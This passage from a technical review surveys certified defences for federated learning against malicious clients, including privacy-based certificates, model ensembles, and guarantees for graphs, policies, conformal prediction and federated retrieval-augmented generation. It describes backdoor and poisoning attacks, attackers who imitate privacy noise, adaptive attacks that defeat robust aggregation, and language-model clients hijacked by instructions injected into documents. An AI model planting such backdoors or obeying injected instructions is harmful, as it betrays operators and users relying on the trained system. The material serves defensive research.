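A smaller $\epsilon$ increases $K$ if the confidences stay the same. But it takes more noise, which makes the model less accurate and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. The clean accuracies that Xie and colleagues list for MNIST make it possible to see both effects. The last column uses clean accuracy as a stand-in for the leading label's confidence on a typical image:

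| Noise $\sigma$ | $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | $K$ at perfect confidence | $K$ at typical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.83 | 99.7% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last column peaks at $\epsilon = 0.63$, where Xie and colleagues report the largest number of attackers. They later report a maximum of about five at $\epsilon \approx 0.4$. The formula also allows this, but only for images with nearly perfect confidence.

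With $\delta = 0.0029$, no input can have a certificate against one attacker if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 5.8, or against two if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.9. These limits do not depend on the data or the model.

### A client that turns malicious

The published values of $K$ are probably about twice as large as they should be. The noise is proportional to $L$, the most that adding or removing one client can change the sum. A client that turns malicious replaces one update with another, which can change the sum by up to $2L$, as in the example above. Levine and Feizi count an altered training example as a removal and an insertion for the same reason.

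The published $\epsilon$ values appear to assume a change of $L$ rather than $2L$. The paper gives its accounting formula for example-level privacy. In the MNIST setting, with 20 of 200 clients picked in each of three rounds and a noise level of 1.8, the formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.62 for a change of $L$, close to the reported 0.6298, and about 1.9 for a change of $2L$. Counting each attacker as two changes halves $K$, so the maximum falls from 4.5 to 2.3, and confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 certify one attacker instead of two. Using an $\epsilon$ of 1.9 in the original formula gives a similar maximum of about 2.0.

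### Results on images and tweets

The main experiments all use tasks with two labels. On CIFAR-10, the model starts from parameters trained without differential privacy on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs. Sent140 contains tweets that the model classifies as positive or negative, and each Twitter account is a client.

| | MNIST, 0 or 1 | CIFAR-10, airplane or bird | Sent140 |
|---|---|---|---|
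| Clients | 200 | 200 | 805 |
| Clients per round | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Training rounds | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy without privacy | 99.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| $\epsilon$ that certifies the most attackers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy at about that $\epsilon$ | 97.4% | 64.4% | 55% |

MNIST is the only dataset where the best setting for the certificate leaves a good model. On Sent140, the model at that setting is about 55% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. At that setting's $\epsilon$, a tweet needs an average confidence of about 61% to be certified against one attacker, so the largest certified numbers of attackers must come from a small group of unusually clear tweets. The training is also very short, and more rounds would increase $\epsilon$ unless the server added more noise.

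For CIFAR-10, a comparison in the appendix gives exact certified accuracies, estimated from 100 models per setting:

| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 2 attackers | At 3 | At 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

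The averaged prediction of 100 models is more accurate than that of a typical single model, so accuracy falls only slightly as $\epsilon$ decreases. But the best setting certifies fewer than half the images against two attackers (1% of the clients). The results for ten attackers are zero because the formula limits $K$ to at most 7.6 at all of these settings.

With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the certified numbers of attackers are small. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the large $\epsilon$ they needed to keep the accuracy reasonable. On MNIST, they again find that certified accuracy depends on both privacy and model quality. On CIFAR-10, they can certify robustness against more attackers when $\epsilon$ is smaller.

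The robustness guarantee also covers fewer attackers when the clients' data are non-IID. Xie and colleagues divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the clients with increasing differences in the amount of data and the mix of labels, and the best setting certified robustness against fewer attackers as these differences grew. The privacy guarantee does not depend on how the data are distributed, but uneven data make the shared model less accurate, which lowers its confidence in the leading label. The best $\epsilon$ on MNIST was about 0.62 for evenly mixed data, 0.28 for moderately uneven data and 0.41 for the most uneven data, so an operator cannot simply copy a value from one dataset to another.

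Private training methods with the same $\epsilon$ can also give different certificates. In one comparison, clipping the whole update at a fixed limit certified robustness against the most attackers on MNIST, while setting the limit to the median length of the clients' updates did best on CIFAR-10 and Sent140. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the median leaks some information about the clients, so the privacy guarantee and the certificate derived from it are not strictly valid for the median-based versions.

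### Plain averages and confidence bounds

Most of the published curves, including those for different values of $\epsilon$, clipping methods and data distributions, use the average over 1,000 trained models in place of the exact expected confidence. They show how privacy and robustness are related, but they are estimates rather than certificates with a known error probability.

One set of results does include a 99% confidence bound for each input. The bound lowers $F_A$ and raises $F_B$ by the sampling correction that CRFL uses for its noisy copies, applied here to trained models instead. For 1,000 models and an error probability of 0.01, the correction is 0.048, so confidences of 1 and 0 become 0.952 and 0.048. At $\epsilon = 0.63$, this reduces the largest possible $K$ from 4.5 to 2.3. If each attacker also counts as two changes, the guarantee covers at most one malicious client out of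 200.

The 99% confidence level applies to each image separately. The MNIST test set has 2,115 zeros and ones, so about 21 of the bounds could be wrong. Dividing the error probability among all the images, as FLCert-P does, raises the correction to 0.078 and lowers the largest $K$ to 1.9, without yet accounting for replaced clients.

In the appendix, Xie and colleagues also try to preserve some privacy. They train 70 CIFAR-10 models, each at $\epsilon = 0.145$, for a combined $\epsilon$ of about 10, and report certificates against up to about four attackers. The confidence level is only 80%, so one bound in five may be wrong.

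### A lower limit on the attacker's loss

Differential privacy also limits how well an attack can succeed on average. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved this for poisoned training examples. Xie and colleagues extended it to malicious clients and called the result certified attack inefficacy.

Choose a loss that is low when the attacker succeeds. For a backdoor, this can be the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger, scored against the attacker's label. The loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum $J_{\max}$. Let $J(C)$ be its expected value after clean training, and $J(C')$ its expected value after $m$ clients have turned malicious. Then

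$$J(C') \ge e^{-m\epsilon} J(C) - \frac{1 - e^{-m\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}\,\delta J_{\max}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The proof applies the privacy inequality to the probability that the loss exceeds each possible value, and adds these probabilities up to get the expected loss.

In one of the MNIST settings, $\epsilon$ is 0.367 and $J_{\max}$ is 0.5. If the clean loss were 0.4, the lower bound on the loss under attack would be 0.28 for one attacker, 0.06 for five, 0.007 for ten, and zero for 14. Ma and colleagues point out that the bound reaches zero only because $\delta$ is positive. With $\delta = 0$, the bound approaches zero without reaching it, and reducing the loss to a tenth takes at least $(\ln 10)/\epsilon$ attackers, which rounds up to seven here.

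Xie and colleagues compared the bound with the losses they measured under real attacks, using 100 models for each estimate. The measured loss is close to the bound when there are few attackers and all their training data are poisoned, but it stays well above the bound when there are more attackers. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, because the server clips them. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in centralised training. Stronger attacks or tighter proofs could close the gap.

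The bound improves steadily as $\epsilon$ falls, without the reversal that affects certified predictions, but it is harder to interpret. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two labels, a model predicts the attacker's label for an input whenever the loss is below $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.5 is therefore possible even when a backdoor works on every input. Since the maximum for MNIST is 0.5, a lower bound on this scale could not rule out complete success for the attacker. The bound is still useful for comparing training methods.

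### Counting clients or counting examples

Example-level differential privacy has the same definition, except that the two datasets differ by one training example instead of one client. If a system provides it, the same formulas for $K$ and the attacker's loss apply, where $m$ is now the number of poisoned examples across all clients.

Xie and colleagues study this with ten clients. Each client trains with DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. Each example belongs to only one client, so the shared model's $\epsilon$ is the largest $\epsilon$ of any client.

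The guarantee holds only if malicious clients follow this procedure and falsify only their data. Xie and colleagues argue that this is realistic when devices run a fixed program, but an attacker who controls the device can replace the program. The certificate does not cover a client that skips the clipping or chooses its own noise. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such clients to plant backdoors, with a fifth of all clients malicious.

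At an $\epsilon$ of about 0.4 on MNIST, example-level training certifies robustness against up to about 12 poisoned examples, while user-level training certifies it against up to about five malicious clients. Xie and colleagues equate five clients with roughly 1,250 examples. But the two digits used have only about 12,700 training images, or 63 per client, so about 320 examples seems closer, which is still far more than 12.

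User-level privacy implies example-level privacy with the same parameters, because changing one example changes only one client. The reverse conversion is very weak, because treating a client with 63 examples as a group multiplies $\epsilon$ by 63, which turns an example-level $\epsilon$ of 0.4 into about 25. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes user-level privacy, which protects the records of one user, from group privacy, which protects any group of a given number of records. This distinction matters if attackers spread their poison across clients, because 63 poisoned examples count as one user-level change if they are all on one client but as 63 changes if each is on a different client.

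### Tighter accounting

The formula for $K$ leaves out much of the available information about the server's noise. A training procedure satisfies many pairs of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, but the formula uses only one. It then extends this pair to $m$ clients by assuming the worst case at every step, although the same outcome is usually not the worst case for every step.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve, called the privacy profile. Let $\delta_m(t)$ be the smallest $\delta$ for which training is $(t, \delta)$-private for a group of $m$. The label is certified if

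$$\max_t e^{-t}\big(F_A - \delta_m(t)\big) + \max_t e^{-t}\big(1 - F_B - \delta_m(t)\big) > 1$$

The left-hand term is a lower bound on the leader's share after the attack. The other term is a lower bound on the combined share of all labels except the runner-up. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, the leader must still be ahead of the runner-up.

A simple case gives an idea of the gain. Suppose that training consists of a single round in which every client takes part. Noise with $\sigma \approx 3.3$ then provides $\epsilon = 0.63$ at $\delta = 0.0029$. For confidences of 0.95 and 0.05, $K$ is 2.3 as before. Using the full profile, the condition becomes

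$$\frac{m}{\sigma} < \frac{\Phi^{-1}(F_A) - \Phi^{-1}(F_B)}{2}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This gives $m < 5.4$. The same models therefore certify five changes instead of two, and there is no longer a maximum at perfect confidence. Replacing a client still counts as two changes.

The 2026 experiments use centralised training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and count the examples an attacker adds or removes. The privacy profile gave stronger certificates than accounting based on Rényi divergence, another common measure of the difference between two distributions. The same work corrected an earlier Rényi-based certificate that had not allowed for the larger influence of a larger group. The method should also work for malicious clients, because UserDP-FedAvg treats clients much as DP-SGD treats examples, but the server would have to select clients at random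 in a way the analysis covers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* takes a different approach and reaches a similar conclusion, that among the measures the framework can use, the family of divergences that defines the privacy profile characterises the tightest certificates.

Xie and colleagues also derive a version based on Rényi differential privacy, in which the privacy loss triples with every additional attacker. This is unnecessarily pessimistic, because the standard group privacy rule triples the loss only when the group doubles in size. For four attackers, their formula multiplies the loss by 81, while the standard rule multiplies it by 9.

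Better accounting for groups was already available in 2024. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) analyses random selection and group size together instead of one after the other. In one example with a group of 16, this increased the number of DP-SGD steps allowed by the same privacy budget from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000. The advantage in a single step shrinks when the noise is large and each step uses a very small share of the data. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) derives similar guarantees, which Google's open-source privacy accounting library includes. A server could use such tools to recalculate certificates from models it has already trained, if it recorded the noise level, the clipping limit and how it selected the clients.

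## Guarantees for graph classifiers, learned policies and prediction sets

Every certificate described so far protects the label a classifier gives to a single input. Federated learning can also train models that classify whole graphs, control machines or return a set of plausible answers. The proofs for these models either guarantee something other than an unchanged label or assume a limit on something other than the number of malicious clients.

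### Graphs: limiting the trigger instead of the attackers

A graph classifier assigns one label to a whole network of nodes and edges. Banks might jointly train one to flag unusual customers from their transactions. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors triggered by a small subgraph, meaning a few nodes with particular features and connections. The attack learns the best place for the trigger in each graph. On the BITCOIN dataset, with 8 of 40 clients malicious, the trained model gave the attacker's label to 99% of test graphs with a four-node trigger.

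The defence leaves training unchanged and splits each test graph into a fixed number of pieces. A hash of each node's ID determines which piece receives that node's features, and a hash of two nodes' IDs determines which piece receives the edge between them. Every piece contains all the nodes, but features assigned to other pieces are set to zero. The trained model classifies each piece, and a vote over the resulting labels gives the final prediction.

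Changing one node's features, or adding or removing one edge, alters only one piece and therefore at most one vote. The bound is the same as FLCert-D's, with pieces in place of models and changes to the graph in place of malicious clients. The label stays the same under any trigger whose number of changes is at most half the winner's lead, after the same correction for ties. A trigger that connects four existing nodes to one another and rewrites their features makes at most ten changes, six to edges and four to nodes. If 30 pieces vote 24 to 6, the certificate covers at most nine changes, so a trigger that makes all ten could change the label. The theorem doesn't cover triggers that add nodes, because a new node would appear in every piece.

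This bound does not depend on the number of malicious clients. The theorem compares the same trained model's predictions with and without the trigger, so it would hold even if all 40 clients were malicious, although the prediction without the trigger might then be wrong. In this respect the defence is closer to randomized smoothing of inputs than to FLCert.

On BITCOIN, where the model's ordinary accuracy is about 73%, Yang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 44% against 13 changes with 30 pieces, and 58% with 50 pieces. Certified accuracy falls further below ordinary accuracy on some other datasets, partly because the model was trained on whole graphs but has to classify sparse pieces. Training it further on pieces helped on the smaller, sparser datasets and hurt on the larger, denser ones.

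With the defence, none of the triggered graphs from their attack received the attacker's label. This result is empirical, not a guarantee, and the attackers had trained their backdoor on whole graphs without preparing for the split. To certify how many malicious clients it can tolerate, a server can instead train separate graph classifiers on separate groups of clients. FLCert's proof applies unchanged because it does not depend on the type of input.

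### Policies: the same action, or a nearby one

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy that maps a state, such as the angle of a pole balanced on a cart, to an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. In the federated version, each client runs its own trials and sends the server an update to a shared policy.

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021) introduced FedPG-BR, which filters out suspicious updates and has a convergence guarantee. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduced an attack that turns the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would take without the attack. On the pole-balancing task, the attack cut the reward under FedPG-BR from the maximum of 500 to 101.

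Their own defence hashes client IDs into $N$ disjoint groups and trains one policy per group. If there are only a few possible actions, such as pushing the cart left or right, the policies vote and FLCert-D's certificate applies directly.

Voting doesn't work when an action is a continuous quantity such as a force, because no two policies may choose exactly the same value. The system then takes the geometric median, the action with the smallest total distance to all the policies' actions. Let $a$ be the combined action without an attack, $a'$ the combined action after an attack by $m$ clients, and $w$ the largest distance between $a$ and any clean policy's action. Fang and colleagues show that for $m < N/2$

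$$\|a' - a\| \le \frac{2w(N-m)}{N-2m}$$

The bound follows from comparing total distances. Suppose that $a'$ lies a distance $D$ from $a$. The $N-m$ unaffected policies chose actions within $w$ of $a$, so moving from $a$ to $a'$ takes the combined action at least $D - 2w$ further from each of them. It can come closer to each corrupted policy's action by at most $D$. Since $a'$ has the smallest total distance, the increase cannot exceed the saving:

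$$(N-m)(D-2w) \le mD$$

Solving for $D$ gives the theorem. With five groups, one malicious client can move the action by at most $2.7w$ and two by at most $6w$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the clean policies nearly agree. It is somewhat loose, since it allows a change of $2w$ even when $m=0$.

Both theorems concern one action in one state, but an operator cares about the total reward. For discrete actions, the guarantee extends to a whole run if the environment's randomness is the same with and without the attack. If every action in the clean run is certified against $m$ malicious clients, the attacked system takes the same actions and visits the same states from start to end. The whole run is therefore certified against the smallest number of malicious clients certified at any step. For continuous actions, even a small deviation changes the next state, and the differences can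 grow from step to step, as they do between training rounds in a single model.

The experiments use far more malicious clients than the theorems cover. By default, Fang and colleagues divide 30 clients, nine of them malicious, into five groups. Five votes can be certified against at most two malicious clients. If each group has six clients, then on average between four and five groups will contain a malicious client.

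The ensemble nevertheless restored FedPG-BR's reward on the pole-balancing task to 500. On a similar task with continuous actions, policies trained with the trimmed mean earned the maximum of 1,000, compared with 153 for a single policy under the same attack. These results must come from the robust aggregation rules inside the groups, because the ensemble still failed when the groups used FedAvg. A discrete vote would need at least 18 groups to tolerate nine attackers, with fewer than two clients in each group.

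### Prediction sets: a guarantee on average

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The operator sets aside calibration examples with known labels and gives each a score, such as one minus the model's probability for the correct label. Suppose there are 99 examples and the 90th smallest score is 0.7. For a new input, the system returns every label with a score of at most 0.7, which is every label the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. This probability, called the coverage, does not depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model will return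 larger sets.

In the federated version, the clients compute scores on their own calibration data and send summaries to the server, which sets the cutoff. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) explains that a malicious client can make the sets too small by reporting falsely low scores, which reduce the cutoff, or too large by reporting falsely high ones.

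If attackers hold 40% of the calibration data and report only zeros, the 90th percentile of all scores is about the 83rd percentile of the honest scores, so coverage drops to about 83%. If they report only the maximum score, the cutoff becomes that maximum and every prediction set contains every label.

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, found much the same in experiments with 40% of clients malicious. Their defence, Rob-FCP, asks each client for a histogram of its scores. In a procedure that resembles Krum, the server calculates each histogram's average distance to its $n-m-1$ nearest neighbours and keeps the $n-m$ clients with the smallest averages. The results for MNIST, with a target of 90%, were:

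| Attack | Defence | Coverage | Average digits per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | none | 80.5% | 1.3 |
| Low scores | Rob-FCP | 89.9% | 1.8 |
| High scores | none | 100% | 10 |
| High scores | Rob-FCP | 90.2% | 1.8 |

The theorem behind Rob-FCP requires fewer malicious clients than honest ones and allows them to send any histogram. Suppose that every client has $s$ calibration examples, that honest clients' data have the same distribution, and that the histograms, with $H$ bins each, cause no rounding error. With probability $1-\beta$, coverage is then at least

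$$1 - \alpha - \frac{Hz}{2\sqrt{s}}\left(1 + \frac{2m}{1 - \frac{m}{n-m}}\right)$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the target and $z = \Phi^{-1}\big(1 - \beta/(2H(n-m))\big)$. Differences between honest clients' data, and rounding, reduce the guarantee further.

The guaranteed coverage approaches the target as $s$ grows, but very slowly. For ten clients, one of them malicious, ten bins and $\beta = 0.1$, coverage is guaranteed to fall below the target by at most $53/\sqrt{s}$. With 10,000 examples per client, a target of 90% therefore gives a guarantee of only 37%. Limiting the loss to five percentage points would take about 1.1 million examples per client. With four malicious clients out of ten, the bound guarantees no coverage until each client has about 190,000 examples. Kang and colleagues describe their bounds as tight based on a test on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but at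 these settings the bound is far below the coverage they measured.

When there are few attackers, a counting argument gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose 20 clients each report 100 scores and one client is malicious. If the server had only the 1,900 honest scores, it would use the 1,711th smallest as its cutoff for 90% coverage. It can allow for the attacker by using the 1,811th smallest of all 2,000 scores instead. At most 100 of the scores up to that point are false, so at least 1,711 are honest and coverage is at least 90%. If the attacker reports only maximum scores, the cutoff is the 1,811th honest score, and coverage rises to about 95%. This works until the attackers hold about 9% of the calibration data, at which point they can force the server to return every label. Filtering, as in Rob-FCP, is meant to keep the prediction sets small beyond that point.

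Rob-FCP protects only the calibration step. A poisoned model makes the sets larger without reducing coverage on ordinary inputs, provided the calibration examples were not used in training. Coverage can fall on inputs with a trigger, because they do not come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A backdoored model could have 90% coverage overall and still leave the correct label out of the set for every triggered input. The certificates for individual labels are stronger in this respect because each applies to a specific input.

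Lari and colleagues also try to protect training, by having clients exchange only a random selection of $M$ of the model's $d$ parameters in each round. They prove that this multiplies the expected energy of each malicious client's disturbance by $M/d$. But their proof is for linear regression and assumes that attackers add random Gaussian noise, so it does not cover attackers who choose their updates deliberately or adapt them to the parameters the server requests.

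### Language models: answers from separate document collections

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) gives a certificate for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model consults documents before answering. Each client keeps its own documents, such as a hospital's records, and scores a list of candidate answers. The server returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with probability $1-\alpha$. Up to $m$ clients may report anything, both during calibration and when a user asks a question. A client whose model obeys malicious instructions in a document counts as one of the $m$.

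The server sends every client the same calibration questions, then considers every group of at least $n-m$ clients that could be the honest ones. For each group, it averages the members' scores and computes the ordinary conformal cutoff. It keeps an answer if the answer's average score in at least one group is within that group's cutoff. The honest clients are one of these groups, so the server never drops an answer that they alone would have kept. The coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the malicious clients report. Unlike Rob-FCP's guarantee, this one does not weaken when there are few calibration questions, and it holds for any $m < n$, although the prediction sets grow with $m$.

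Using the same group for both steps keeps the sets smaller. Dubey and colleagues give an example with 16 clients, two of them malicious, and a question about which of four materials conducts electricity. A lower score means a more plausible answer. The honest clients report 0 on every calibration question, and on the materials question they report 0 for copper and 0.1 for wood. The malicious clients report 0.8 during calibration and 0.9 for every material. If the server chose the two groups separately, it could take a cutoff of 0.114 from a group that includes both attackers, compare it with the honest clients' 0.1 for wood, and keep wood. But within any single group, the average for wood is exactly 0.1 above the cutoff, so using one group for both steps returns only copper.

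The experiments used 16 clients, usually with at most two malicious, and a target of 90%. One set used GPT-2, a small early language model, on four multiple-choice benchmarks, three of them medical. Another used 16 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, some hijacked by injected instructions. The method reached the target whenever the number of malicious clients stayed within the declared limit. GPT-2's answers were close to chance, so those tests measure how much robustness enlarges the sets, not how useful the answers are. In simulations where attackers reported low scores during calibration and high ones afterwards, five of seven common ways of combining scores missed the target, one by more than 30 percentage points.

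The theorem requires every honest client's model and documents to stay fixed, so it does not cover federated fine-tuning, where clients jointly adapt a language model and attackers can change its parameters. A general search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no certificate for fine-tuning against a bounded number of malicious clients. The proof in *VFEFL* (2025) allows any number of malicious clients, but it bounds the distance between the trained and optimal parameters, and it assumes a strongly convex loss and a clean dataset on the server.

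Voting could in principle fill this gap, since FLCert already covers next-word prediction and a reply is written one word at a time. If separately fine-tuned models voted on each word under a fixed tie rule, the whole reply would be certified against the number of attackers tolerated at its least robust word, as with a sequence of discrete actions. A single close vote would therefore leave a long reply without a certificate.

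## The case for defences without a certificate

Certified methods lose accuracy even when nobody attacks, because an ensemble trains each model on the data of only a few clients, and CRFL and private training add noise. An operator can instead train one model on all clients' data, protect it with robust aggregation, clipping or a filter for suspicious updates, and rely on tests against known attacks.

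Giving up the certificate can improve accuracy. Cao and colleagues found FedAvg more accurate than FLCert on all five of their datasets when no clients were malicious. Uncertified defences also lose some accuracy, but often not much. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20 clients and no attack, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* reports 71.7% accuracy for FedAvg and between 61.0% and 70.0% for six uncertified defences. Some uncertified defences also stop the attacks that researchers try on them. SparseFed, for example, stopped most backdoor attempts in its developers' main tests without certifying any prediction.

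### Single models against ensembles

Cao and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They divided 1,000 clients with non-IID MNIST data into 200 groups and trained each group's model with FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or FLTrust. With each rule, they also trained a single model on all the clients. They attacked both systems with untargeted attacks meant to lower accuracy and a backdoor that makes the model classify any digit carrying a small trigger as a 0.

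With few or no attackers, the single models were generally at least as accurate as the ensembles, and the backdoor worked no more often on them. The ensembles did better once there were many attackers. The untargeted attack stops a plain FedAvg model from learning anything if even one malicious client takes part, so the good results for single models under that attack come from the robust rules.

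FLTrust, an earlier method by Cao, Gong and two colleagues, was the exception. Its single model and its ensemble both stayed robust throughout. In FLTrust, the server has its own small clean dataset, in this case 100 training examples. Each round, the server computes an update from these examples and gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own. A majority of malicious clients cannot outvote this reference update, because it doesn't come from the clients.

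For an operator who can obtain 100 clean examples, this is a strong argument against training 200 models. But the untargeted attack on FLTrust was designed for the trimmed mean, so the experiment doesn't show how FLTrust would fare against an attacker who knew about the server's reference update and adapted the attack to it.

When few clients were malicious, FLCert reached its highest certified accuracy with groups that trained using FLTrust, because the server's clean examples helped small groups train more accurate models. An operator with such examples can therefore use FLTrust and still get a certificate.

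Cao and colleagues also include CRFL in their comparison of certified accuracy, where it drops to zero with a single malicious client. They derived the zero from the fact that a malicious client can change its data by more than any certified radius allows, which leaves CRFL without a certificate against an unrestricted client. They did not attack CRFL, so the zero does not measure how well it withstands actual attacks.

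### Attacks on CRFL

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* tested CRFL and six uncertified defences against a new backdoor attack. The tests trained neural networks on non-IID data from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with four malicious clients out of 20. When CRFL added noise of 0.001 to every parameter, the new attack still succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered images. The same noise stopped two older attacks on Tiny-ImageNet.

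CRFL resisted a simple backdoor attack better than a more elaborate one. On Tiny-ImageNet, after 50 rounds, a backdoor planted by ordinary training on triggered images worked 51% of the time against CRFL. The full attack, which also changes some of the model's weights directly and tunes the trigger, worked 99% of the time.

More noise stopped the backdoor in most rounds once the radius computed from CRFL's formula was larger than the trigger, but the model lost nearly half of its accuracy. The radius agreed with the outcome for this one attack, but this does not confirm CRFL's theorem, which covers neither neural networks nor malicious clients that edit their model's weights directly. For the same reason, the attack's success at low noise does not contradict any certificate.

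The uncertified defences did no better overall. The new attack defeated all three that try to clean the model after aggregation and the three that filter or reweight updates, although Bulyan took longer to break. In theory, Bulyan tolerates up to four malicious clients among 20. With two, the backdoor worked on about 10% of triggered images on both datasets after 100 rounds, but with four it worked on 61% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet. The study still recommends Bulyan and CRFL as the most helpful defences against backdoors when some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

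The study did not test attacks on the ensemble of Cao, Jia and Gong, on the grounds that training hundreds of models takes too many resources for practical use. This is a fair objection to deploying ensembles, but it means the comparison omits the certified method that covers the widest range of attacks.

### Attacks on private training

Private training has done well in its own developers' tests. Xie and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models with two, three, five and ten malicious clients out of 200. The attacks included backdoors and flipped labels, both with scaled-up updates, and updates optimised to do the most damage. Accuracy stayed high, and Xie and colleagues describe the method as strongly resistant compared with six uncertified defences.

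The result for ten attackers is the most informative because the models' certificates cover no images at that number, so the resistance the models showed there went beyond the guarantee. But the tested system averages many separately trained models, which may account for part of that resistance, so a single private model may resist less well.

Li and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about example-level private training, in which the clients add the noise themselves. In their experiments, 30 of 120 clients take part in each round, and six of those 30 are normally malicious. The server also runs one of six uncertified defences, which discard or limit suspicious updates.

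Three types of attacker appear in the comparison. Some add the same noise as everyone else, and some skip it. The third type coordinates so that each malicious update looks like a noisy honest one while the backdoor survives the averaging. These are the backdoor's success rates on MNIST at $\epsilon = 5$:

| Defence on the server | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip the noise | Attackers imitate the noise |
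|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSight and FLAME catch attackers who skip the noise, because their updates stand out from the noisy ones. When the attackers imitate the noise, no defence in the table helps. Across four datasets and all six defences, this attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it. The attack was weaker when there was less noise. At $\epsilon = 10$, its success on MNIST fell to between 11% and 14% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed. Privacy noise can therefore make detection worse for operators who want to combine the two.

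None of this contradicts a certificate. The example-level guarantee does not cover attackers who skip or imitate the prescribed noise, and attackers who do add it far exceed the number of poisoned examples it can cover. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the value that Xie and colleagues use for example-level training, the guarantee at $\epsilon = 5$ cannot certify any prediction against more than one poisoned example. Each malicious client here holds about 250 examples if the 60,000 MNIST images are divided evenly.

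The user-level guarantee is also unaffected, because there the server clips every client's update and adds the noise itself. Li and colleagues point out that their attack has nothing to imitate when clients add no noise. When they tested strong server noise on top of the clients' noise, the backdoor's success fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. Honest updates carried both layers of noise in that test, so it probably overstates how much server noise alone would reduce accuracy.

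### Attacks designed for the defence

The case for uncertified defences rests on how well they resist attacks in experiments, so it depends on which attacks people have tried. Accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. It falls whenever someone finds a stronger attack, while certified accuracy stays the same.

Robust rules have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of those defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Their attacker knows the server's rule and its settings, and sees the honest updates before sending its own. One to four malicious clients were enough to defeat each of the seven. With eight, the backdoor worked on more than 98% of triggered images against all seven.

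Fenaux and colleagues argue that these defences fail because each handles only one kind of attack. Filters and robust rules stop updates that differ greatly from the honest ones, but let small deviations through. Fine-tuning the model on clean data afterwards removes weakly planted backdoors but not strong ones. They therefore combined the two, using 2,000 clean images for the fine-tuning, which is less than an average client holds. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence, with the backdoor's success rate at that number:

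| Defence | On its own | With fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (99.6%) | 1 (87.5%) |
| Clipping each update | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | held at 8 (26.9%) |
| Median of means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | held at 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | held at 8 (35.5%) |

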